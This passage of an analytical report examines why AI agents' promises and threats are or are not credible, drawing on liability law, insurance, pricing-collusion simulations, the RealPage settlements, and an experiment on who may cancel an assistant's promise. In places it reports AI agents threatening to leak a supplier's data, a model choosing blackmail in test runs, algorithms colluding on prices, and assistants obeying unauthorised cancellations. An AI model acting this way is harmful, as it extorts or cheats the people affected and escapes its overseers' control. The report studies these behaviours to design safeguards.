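The same arithmetic could make the retailer's threat to publish credible. In the earlier example, *T* was £3,000 and publishing cost £7,200. If the retailer has 1,000 suppliers, and publishing one supplier's data would frighten 50 others into cutting their prices by £4,000 each, *T* rises to £200,000 and the retailer lets the agent publish. The threat's credibility rises from 0.07 to 0.97, the same as for a firm that nobody can sue.

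Liability for one supplier's loss is too small to offset a gain from fifty. If half of the fifty recovered their money by proving duress, *T* would still be £100,000. Other penalties, such as prosecution or suppliers leaving, would have to make up the difference. These become more likely as the retailer's reputation grows, because it can't frighten fifty suppliers without letting them know what it did, and some will tell the police. The insurer, by contrast, can safely advertise its toughness because defending a claim in court is legal.

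To get the full benefit of a tough reputation, a retailer would have to announce that its agent's threats are company policy, and then it could no longer back down from one by calling it a software error.

### Threats that the law allows

Many threats are lawful, and some are useful. A wholesaler may threaten to stop supplying a shop that doesn't pay its bills, and a landlord may threaten to sue a tenant who has damaged the property. A firm with goods and lawyers can carry out both kinds of threat, but an AI agent without a principal could hardly make either believable, because it has no goods to withhold and can't sue anyone, since it isn't a legal person.

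Some of these are warnings in Schelling's sense, because the firm would gain by acting. If a customer owes £3,000 and suing costs £600, the firm will probably sue. But if the customer owes £200, the firm would regret suing, so saying it will sue is a threat. As with the insurer, the threat becomes believable because others are watching, in this case other debtors. Carrying out a lawful threat creates no liability (*qL* is zero) and usually loses the firm little custom, so even a modest *T* can justify it.

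Whether a threat is lawful can depend on the firm's demand, market position and purpose, as well as on the act it threatens. Reporting a theft to the police is lawful. A shop that tells a thief to return a stolen coat or face the police is probably within its rights, but if it demands £5,000 for its silence, it may be committing blackmail. A firm can normally choose whom to supply, but competition law may stop a dominant firm from using a refusal to drive out a rival. An agent that knows only which acts are legal could therefore make illegal threats.

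The law also enforces some promises and forbids others. Courts enforce a promise to pay a refund, but competitors who promise each other to keep prices high are breaking the law.

| | Law and public opinion usually support it | Law and public opinion usually punish it |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise** | Refund a customer | Keep prices high if a competitor does too |
| **Threat** | Sue over an unpaid debt | Publish a supplier's confidential data |

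Accountability should make the commitments in the table's left column more credible and those in the right column less credible. The original claim compared a refund with a leak, which are in opposite corners of the table. It fails if we compare a cartel with a debt collector.

Promises have one advantage even in the left-hand column, because a customer can enforce her refund but a debtor won't complain if the firm forgets to sue. The law makes the promise more credible, but it only permits the threat, whose credibility depends on *T* alone. The exceptions are cases where a third party wants the threat carried out. For example, a bank that is legally required to report suspected money laundering can be fined for staying silent, so customers should believe its agent when it says it will report them.

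### Promises at the customers' expense

In a price-fixing agreement, each firm usually promises to keep its price high if the other does, and threatens to start a price war if the other cuts. The law treats this promise and threat in the opposite way from the refund and the leak. Customers can sue a firm for keeping the promise, but its competitor can't sue if the firm breaks it. A price war is normally legal and pleases customers.

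Pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices without any agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that sold similar products and used separate algorithms to set their prices. In each period, each algorithm picked one of 15 prices, with both firms' prices from the previous period as input. It kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price, given those previous prices, and updated the table as results came in. At first the algorithms chose mostly at random, and later they almost always chose the price with the highest estimated profit.

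Nobody instructed the algorithms to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices, yet they earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that the firms could have made by acting as a monopoly. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues concluded that a learned threat of punishment kept prices up. In support of this, the share of the extra profit earned fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent when they made the algorithms give much less weight to future profits.

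In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute that explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, then stopped the learning and examined what each pair would do. The high prices and apparent punishment appeared again. But in 960 pairs, an algorithm also cut its price after its partner *raised* one, which is hard to explain as cartel enforcement. They then calculated the best response to each partner. The single price cut that Calvano and colleagues tested lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best available deviation raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average, and the algorithms kept prices high because they had never found it.

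Results from a different kind of algorithm offer more support for the punishment theory. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations. Most simulations therefore had no effective threat, and the test covered only one-period cuts.

If no threat holds the prices up, they probably depend on pricing habits that the two algorithms developed while training together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms that had trained separately, about 80 per cent of the excess price disappeared. A firm that feared liability could then remove much of the excess by replacing or retraining its algorithm, even if the algorithm had no information about the law.

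Liability can also influence an algorithm through its profits. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two agents using the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods. When they were prompted to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, their average price was 57 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A warning that somebody was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 per cent. Deducting expected damages from their profits, in amounts that grew with the overcharge, reduced it to 8 per cent.

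Garra never told the agents about the damages. They saw only that high prices earned less than before, and lowered them. In the blackmail tests, by contrast, the company's losses had no obvious influence on the model. But Garra ran only seven markets per condition with one model. The damages also arrived every period, whereas a real court might take years to award them, and the agent may have been replaced by then.

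### The RealPage settlements

The largest real dispute involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest American apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software helped landlords collude. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a 15 October 2026 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

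The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says that the settling defendants deny all wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. The case therefore doesn't establish that any landlord colluded. It also differs from the simulations, where each algorithm worked alone, because competing landlords allegedly fed confidential data into RealPage's software.

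The federal government brought a separate case. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing under its settlement with the Justice Department, which a judge in North Carolina approved in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage has to change its software instead. The news site PYMNTS lists the terms, which include:

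- no use of competitors' non-public data to help determine rents;
- no training on data from active leases;
- no features that prevent price reductions;
- oversight by a monitor whom the court appoints.

The ban on features that prevent price reductions affects credibility. A landlord who expects a competitor's software to resist rent cuts has less reason to fear that the competitor will undercut him. Such a feature would make a promise to keep rents high more believable, and it would reassure other landlords even if no one had made a promise.

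States and cities have pursued individual landlords. LivCor, one such landlord, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved the deal in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports that the District of Columbia has settled with two more landlords for a total of $9.3 million. A legal expert told Strupp that the renters' settlement did not necessarily resolve the issue of algorithmic pricing.

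These sums may be too small to deter a large landlord. If 50 defendants shared the renters' settlement equally, each would pay about $7.2 million. A landlord with 10,000 flats could collect that much by adding less than $9 a month to the rent for the seven years that the settlement covers. (The real shares will have differed, and defending the case was expensive too.)

Still, no renter would have sued alone over $9 a month. American class actions combine many small claims into one, which solves the problem customers face when a firm breaks a £40 promise. They also give firms a reason to break promises when doing so harms thousands of people slightly.

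### Firms with nothing to lose

So far this report has assumed that principals can pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examines what happens when they can't. He calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot fully pay what a court finds it owes.

Suppose a small company with £50,000 runs an AI agent that handles other firms' confidential data. Without supervision, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the agent publishes some of that data and causes £1 million of harm. Supervision would cost £20,000 a year and reduce that chance to 2 per cent. It would prevent £80,000 of harm a year on average, so it is worth the money.

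A company that could pay £1 million would buy the supervision because it would save £80,000 in expected damages. The small company can lose no more than its £50,000, so supervision saves it only 8 per cent of that, or £4,000, and it will not buy it. It would need about £250,000 in assets before supervision was worth the cost, and raising the damages to £10 million would not change its decision.

The same limit applies to harm that a firm causes on purpose. A company with little money has little to fear from carrying out a threat, so its targets have more reason to believe the threat. A larger group could exploit this by running its agent through a subsidiary with almost no assets. The supplier might recognise the group's name at the bottom of an email and not realise that it could sue only the subsidiary.

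An agent with no identifiable owner is worse still. It might hold cryptocurrency and rent its own computing power while whoever set it up stays hidden. There would be nobody for a customer to sue or for the target of a threat to contact. The agent could still make a believable promise by paying first or by leaving money with someone both sides trust.

States have money and are easy to find, but state immunity generally prevents people from suing a foreign government in their own country's courts. Britain and the United States make an exception for commercial dealings, so a court there can make a foreign ministry pay for office chairs its agent orders. An exile threatened by the ministry's agent will find it much harder to sue, and even a successful claimant may struggle to seize a state's property. Legal accountability would thus support the ministry's promises but do little to restrain its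 threats. If anything restrains those threats, it is sanctions, diplomatic pressure or the fear of retaliation.

### Insurance, deposits and minimum capital

Legislators can require firms to hold enough money to pay for likely harm, or to insure against it. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), either requirement can make firms more careful, but it can also keep firms with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

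Insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is. In the example, a fair premium would be £20,000 a year with supervision and £100,000 without it. The small company would save £80,000 on its premium by spending £20,000 on supervision, so it would supervise its agent. The premium and supervision together would cost £40,000, which it can only just afford.

If the insurer can't tell who supervises and who doesn't, it has to charge everyone the same. The company then gains nothing by supervising, so the insurer expects it not to and charges £100,000. A richer company that can pay this may become less careful than before, because the insurer now bears losses the company used to bear. The small company can't pay and has to close. That might be the right result if its business is worth less than the harm, but it would be a waste if cheap supervision could have made the agent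 safe.

A deposit, or bond, avoids some of these problems. Whoever runs the agent leaves money with a third party, which pays victims if the agent breaks a promise or causes harm. Victims don't need to find the owner, so a bond could work even for an anonymous agent. But the money can't be used for anything else while the third party holds it, so a £1 million bond would exclude the small company just as a £1 million capital requirement would.

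Many insurers have been cautious about covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional general liability clauses, available from January 2026, that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for some professional and management liability cover. A retailer whose policy has such a clause may be less able to pay than its customers assume.

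Others saw a business opportunity in insuring AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for claims against companies whose AI tools perform badly. The cover pays out if a tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it, so one wrong answer from a chatbot that is otherwise as accurate as expected may not qualify. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a scheme that combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. The audits let an insurer see how carefully a firm runs its agent, which addresses Shavell's main worry.

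Insurance is better suited to mistakes than to threats. Liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured firm intended, because otherwise a firm could insure itself against its own crimes. If the small company's agent published a supplier's data by accident, the insurer might pay. If a manager had ordered it, the insurer could refuse, leaving the supplier with a claim against a company that has £50,000. Compulsory motor insurance in Britain addresses this problem by generally requiring the insurer to pay the victim even when the driver caused the crash deliberately. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the driver.

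## Designing agents whose promises hold and whose threats do not

Insurance and deposits help people recover money after an AI agent breaks its word or does harm. A firm can also design its agent to do these things less often. Part of the design is deciding who may cancel a promise. Schelling gave that power to the person who receives the promise, but language models often accept a cancellation from anyone who sends one.

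### Who may cancel a promise

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, an experiment from October 2026, tested six models, each acting as the shared assistant in a company's chat workspace. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room once an agenda is final, and it promises to. Someone then tells it not to book the room. After some unrelated messages, the assistant receives an automatic notice that the agenda is final, and either books the room or doesn't.

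The researchers scripted 1,440 such episodes, used a quarter of them for tuning, and reported results for the rest. They varied who cancelled: Alice herself, a colleague she had named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager, or a bot. They also varied the form of the cancellation, which could be an outright statement, a hint, or a report that Alice had changed her mind.

The assistant can make two opposite errors. It can drop a promise on the word of someone with no right to cancel it, which the researchers call *unauthorized release*, or it can carry out a promise that Alice has already cancelled. A test has to measure both, because an assistant could avoid the first error by never dropping a promise, or the second by dropping every promise.

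The larger models mostly made the first error. When their instructions did not say who could cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs when a colleague directly told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 per cent. When the manager directly told them to, the figures were 97 and 100 per cent. The researchers did not count the manager's cases as mistakes, because a company with no stated policy might well let managers cancel their staff's requests. Still, a customer waiting for a refund would want to know that a manager's message can make the agent drop the refund.

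Smaller models tended to forget cancellations. Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69 per cent of runs after Alice had told it directly not to. It would acknowledge her message, then make the booking a few turns later.

The researchers next added a one-paragraph policy to the instructions. Under this policy, only the person who made a request, or someone that person had named, could cancel it. Managers had no automatic power to cancel requests, and the assistant should check with the requester if anyone else tried. Every model improved, but the policy did not fix the forgetting. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 62 per cent of validly cancelled promises with the policy, compared with 67 per cent without it.

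A ledger worked better against forgetting. Five of the models kept a list of their promises, which they saw again after every message. With the ledger alone, Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 67 per cent to 6. But in 42 to 85 per cent of the runs that contained an invalid cancellation, the models recorded it in the ledger, and they then followed their own notes. They did best with the policy and the ledger together.

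| Share of episodes handled correctly | No policy | Policy | Policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 50% | 81% | Not tested |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 35% | 63% | 73% |
| **Gemma-4-12B** | 36% | 59% | 67% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 32% | 44% | 48% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 25% | 35% | 40% |

Under this strict scoring, an assistant counted as correct only if it also told Alice when it dropped her request because of her delegate's decision or because the task had become impossible.

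The ledger's contents affect whether a model carries out cancelled promises. When the researchers showed Gemma a note of whom each promise was for, but not whether it still stood, the share of cancelled promises it carried out rose from 53 to 74 per cent. The note still described the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Without a policy, five of the six models also usually obeyed a colleague who told them to go ahead after Alice had cancelled. A shop's agent with the same habit might place an order that the customer had called off.

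The experiment did not test threats, and its workplace was artificial. The researchers wrote all the messages, including the original promise, and nobody but Alice answered questions. One of the six scored tasks was faulty because it asked for an announcement without supplying the text. Without that task, GPT-6.1 Sol's score under the policy rises to 90 per cent. The larger limitation for a firm is that nobody in these episodes gained from a broken promise. The experiment tested whether a model can identify whose statements have authority, which is easier than resisting an employer who would like to keep £1,000.

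### Stopping an act without ending the duty

If the retailer copied the workplace policy and let no manager stop its agent from sending £1,000, it would lose its override, and with it the power to block the publication of a supplier's data. It can instead let a manager stop the payment without ending its duty to the customer, although a cancellation usually does both. Only the customer can release the retailer from that duty, and if she has not, it owes her compensation.

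Contract law already works much like this. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* illustrates it with a buyer and a seller who each start with something worth 1 to them. If they trade, each ends up with 3. If one takes the other's goods or money without giving anything in return, the cheat ends up with 5 and the victim with nothing, so neither dares to go first. Once they can sign a contract, a court makes the cheat pay *expectation damages*, which are usually the agreed price, plus some legal costs. Cheating then leaves the cheat with 2 instead of the 3 from trading, so both prefer to trade.

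A firm can build this payment into its override instead of waiting for a lawsuit. Whenever its staff cancel a promise, the system pays the promisee what she has lost. The retailer would save nothing by cancelling the refund for the cooker, because it would owe the customer the same £1,000. It would cancel only when keeping a promise costs it more than breaking the promise costs the other side. (A firm could instead limit its override to stopping harmful acts, but it would have to define harm in advance.)

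The retailer could also cancel the compensation, so the customer still needs access to a court or an ombudsman, though she would rarely have to use it. No study has tested this kind of compensation with AI agents. The case for it rests on contract law and simple models like this one.

### Promising in a company's name

A customer can claim compensation only if she knows who owes it. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel point out that every theory of who should pay for an agent's acts assumes that somebody can tell which agent acted. They criticise a bill before Argentina's Congress that would let AI agents run companies. The bill would make such a company liable for harm its agents cause, but provides no public register, digital keys or disclosure of owners to help a victim find the right company.

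Each promise from a retailer's agent should give the legal name of the company that owes it. That company should be the one with the money, not a subsidiary with none. An agent can type any name at the bottom of an email, so the customer also needs a way to check it, such as a page on the retailer's website that lists the promise under a reference number. This proposal rests on legal argument, and nobody appears to have measured how much a verified name adds to people's trust.

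The agent also needs limits on how much it can promise without a person's approval, both per promise and in total. In the earlier model, customers could believe each of the retailer's promises up to £2,000. Suppose the retailer's reputation is worth £800,000 in total, and customers recover what they are owed 60 per cent of the time. The same formula then gives £2 million as the most the retailer can credibly owe at any one time. If a faulty batch of cookers led the agent to promise £1,000 each to 5,000 customers, every promise would be within the £2,000 limit, but paying them all would cost £5 million. Defaulting on them all would cost £3.8 million, made up of £3 million in damages and the £800,000 reputation. Because defaulting would be £1.2 million cheaper, customers could not rely on the retailer to keep all the promises.

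Even a small promise is unsafe if the agent cannot keep it. Tang and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Searle's view that a promise is defective if the speaker cannot perform the promised act. Before a message goes out, software can check each promise against the agent's tools and refer any that the agent can't keep to a member of staff.

The retailer should then record whom it owes, what it owes and by when, whether the promise still stands, and who last changed the entry. The ledger results support this more directly than any experiment supports the other choices. They also suggest that the agent should not be able to change the record just because someone tells it to. The retailer could let only the customer's account mark a promise as released, and record a manager's instruction to stop as a cancellation for which it owes compensation. Sending the customer a copy of the entry would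 help her prove her claim.

### A published rule against unlawful threats

The firm can publish a rule that it will cancel any unlawful threat its agent makes. It should also give suppliers a telephone number that someone answers. Putting the rule in the agent's instructions is worth doing but not enough, since Claude Opus 4 still used blackmail in 37 per cent of Anthropic's test runs after being told not to use personal affairs as leverage. A person should have to approve irreversible acts, such as sending confidential files outside the company.

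The retailer should add that it will return anything it gains from such a threat. Otherwise it could still profit by tolerating the agent's threats and backing down whenever a supplier refused.

Publishing the rule makes cancelling a threat something the retailer has promised to do. A supplier that calls the number and gets no help can then complain that the retailer broke its promise, and the retailer can no longer say it didn't know. Without the rule, a supplier that hears nothing more from the agent is merely relieved. No experiment has tested a company's published rule, so the evidence is indirect. In the first nuclear survey, the public found a threat less believable when a person could still decide not to carry it out.

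### A purchasing agent at work

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent promises to buy 2,000 kettles from a supplier in March at £20 each, a total of £40,000. The agent's limit for orders is £50,000, much higher than its limit for refunds, because a supplier with a written order is likely to sue and win. The order names the retailer as the buyer, and the record names the supplier's sales director as the only person who can release the retailer from the order.

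In January, someone emails to say that the supplier no longer wants the order. The sender might be a confused employee, or a competitor that wants to sell its own kettles. An agent that behaved like the larger models without a policy would probably drop the order. This agent asks the sales director, who says that the order stands.

Then the price of kettles falls, and the retailer expects to resell them for only £12 each. It would lose £16,000 by going ahead. Each kettle costs the supplier £15 to make. If the supplier has not started work, cancelling would cost it £10,000 in lost profit. If it has already made the kettles and can sell them elsewhere for only £10 each, cancelling would cost it £20,000.

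| When the retailer considers cancelling | Loss from buying the kettles | Compensation for cancelling | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the supplier starts work** | £16,000 | £10,000 | Cancels and pays |
| **After the supplier has made the kettles** | £16,000 | £20,000 | Buys the kettles |

The supplier earns the same profit in both cases, so it can safely buy materials as soon as the order arrives. If the retailer could cancel for free, it would do so in both cases, and the supplier would be unwise to start work without a deposit.

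During the next negotiation, the agent threatens to publish the supplier's cost data unless the supplier cuts its price by 10 per cent. The supplier knows that a person has to approve any release of confidential files. Suppose it thinks this check would fail one time in fifty, and that if it did, the agent would carry out the threat seven times in ten. The threat's credibility is 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014. Publication would cost the supplier £10,000, so refusing costs it £140 on average, compared with £4,000 for the price cut. It refuses and rings the retailer, which withdraws the threat.

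The agent still has a lawful way to press for a better price. If another supplier offers the same kettles for £19, the agent can say it will move the order unless the current supplier goes below that. This is a warning in Schelling's sense, so the current supplier should believe it. But it saves only about £1 per kettle, half of what the threat demanded.

### Rivals with no accountable owner

A rival whose agent does not have to stop at warnings could buy more cheaply. Suppose nobody can trace the rival's agent to an owner, and the same threat gets it the kettles at £18 while the retailer pays £19. The rival's one disadvantage is that nobody can trust it to pay later. If the supplier demands payment three months early and money costs the rival 8 per cent a year, that adds about 36p per kettle, which still leaves the rival 64p ahead.

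Closing the gap takes stronger remedies. The supplier can ask a court to forbid publication or go to the police, and afterwards it can refuse to sell to the rival again. Refusing to sell is a powerful remedy if the rival needs more kettles. If the rival makes £5 profit on each kettle, losing its supply of 2,000 costs it £10,000, more than the £4,000 it gained from the threat. Online marketplaces could make refusal easier by admitting only agents that name a legal counterparty.

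These remedies fail against an extortionist who wants money and doesn't buy kettles, since there is no trade to refuse. They also fail if the agent can return under another name, or if it belongs to a buyer so large that the supplier can't afford to lose its business. Competing suppliers who agree to boycott a buyer may be breaking competition law. Lawsuits need a defendant, so legal remedies are weakest against agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents the abstract of a law article that separates these agents from those developed and deployed by one firm and those developed by one known firm and deployed by another.

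In such cases an accountable firm may lose business to a ruthless rival. But it would gain little by abandoning its rule and making threats of its own. Suppliers know that the firm can be sued, so most would refuse its demands, and it would then have to back down or carry out the threat and face a lawsuit. The rival has an advantage because it has no accountable owner, and the firm cannot gain that advantage by changing its agent's instructions.

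### Tools that also help blackmailers

Another worry is that better tools for making commitments will also help blackmailers. It came up in response to *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025), which concerns promises people make to AI systems. A company that wants an AI system to be safe and useful for a few years might offer to reward it afterwards. Since the system cannot sign a contract, Nardo suggests that the company sign contracts with several people the system trusts, who would each promise the system to spend the reward as it asks. Courts could enforce the contracts, but not the promises to the system.

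Stephen Fowler replied that this line of research makes credible blackmail threats more likely and does more harm than good. He does not explain how, but some parts of the scheme would be more useful to a blackmailer than others. The contracts would help little, because a court would not enforce an agreement to publish stolen data, and anyone who signed one would create evidence against themselves.

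The unenforceable part of the scheme is easier to misuse. Nardo now thinks most of the scheme's credibility would come from particular people reliably keeping their word. A reputation for always doing what they say makes their threats more believable as well as their promises. Another commenter proposed locking the reward in a *smart contract*, a program that would hold the money and pay it out once the chosen judges signalled that the conditions were met. A blackmailer could use a similar program to lock in a payment to whoever publishes a file, and could then no longer be talked out of it.

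The retailer's design mostly relies on tools of the first kind, such as named companies, compensation and courts. Its ledger is an exception, because it makes an agent more faithful to what it has written down, which might include threats. The retailer can prevent this by making the agent name, in every entry, somebody who wants the act done and could release the retailer from it. There is such a person for a refund but not for a threat to publish the supplier's data, so the ledger would reject the threat. A warning that the retailer will change suppliers doesn't need an entry, because the retailer can decide when the time comes whether changing is still worthwhile.

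### Firms that disclaim everything

A firm could also adopt most of this design and then add terms saying that nothing its agent writes is binding. If a court upheld those terms, the retailer would lose only £800 in custom by breaking its £1,000 promise about the cooker, and the promise's credibility would drop from 0.97 to 0.07. The supplier never agreed to the customers' terms, so the retailer would still be liable for publishing the supplier's data. The threat's credibility would therefore stay at 0.07, and outsiders would believe neither the promise nor the threat.

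That assumes customers know about the terms when the agent makes the promise. Those who don't will go on trusting the agent, so the retailer can disclaim liability without losing their business. One remedy is a standard line in the agent's message stating that the named company guarantees the refund and giving the amount. Customers could learn to distrust promises without it. The law would have to stop firms from giving the guarantee in one place and withdrawing it in another. The Air Canada ruling gives some support for this, since the tribunal said that customers need not check one part of a website against another.

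### Letting the agent own property

Salib and Goldstein propose backing an AI system's promises with legal rights instead. They argue that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. They aim to prevent a war between humans and AI systems with different goals. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

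A treaty between humans and AI systems would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. But in a small trade, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time, the courts would still be there to award damages if one side failed to deliver. Each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than they could have by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept that each side should still attack if it expects the other to, though they give reasons to expect peace.

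In the count of 1,667 trades, distant gains are worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just raise the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth even 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. The argument therefore works only if trades are large or follow each other quickly.

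Under their proposal, the agent's own property would back its promises. If an agent with £50,000 broke a promise to pay a customer £1,000, she could sue the agent, and the court could take the money from its account. The agent would no longer be like Schelling's contractor, who cannot find work because he has no assets. But it would need enough property to cover all its promises, and it would have to act as though it wanted to keep that property. Salib and Goldstein argue that it need not be conscious to do this, as long as it responds to incentives. They also argue that threatening to punish an AI system achieves nothing if it already expects humans to switch it off, and the models in the blackmail tests were in much the same position.

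Promises could remain more credible than unlawful threats without a firm, because the same people would still have reason to sue. But no retailer could step in, so the agent would have to restrain itself. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that it does whatever protects its property, and that it otherwise follows through seven times in ten, as before. Its promises would have a credibility of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and its unlawful threats 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The gap now equals the chance that liability guides the agent's behaviour, whereas before it equalled the chance that the retailer steps in. If the agent ignores liability, the gap disappears. In either case, its lawful threats would become more credible, because it could sue people and withhold its own goods.

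Nardo doubts that such rights are desirable or will arrive soon. A commenter on Nardo's proposal objects that the rights would make AI systems harder to control, because people could no longer modify a system without its consent. That would also weaken the override.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), the paper on which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib based their blog post, later gave people a larger role. It proposes an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and people own. The company could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to identify themselves. Its property would be separate from theirs, which the paper counts as an advantage because few people want to give an agent unlimited access to their bank account. But if an A-corp has only £50,000, a customer may be unable to claim more than that, however rich its owners are.

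Argentina's bill tries to solve part of this problem. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human legal representative and a human founder with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. A customer who deals with the company years later may not have that protection. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) fear that the bill would turn the country into a laboratory of artificial impunity.

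The law article on Marginal Revolution observes that companies, Hindu idols and even rivers with legal personality have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned and replaced under the law. An A-corp would have human owners, but perhaps no person would read its messages. A supplier it threatened would know whom to sue, but might not be able to reach anyone before the deadline.
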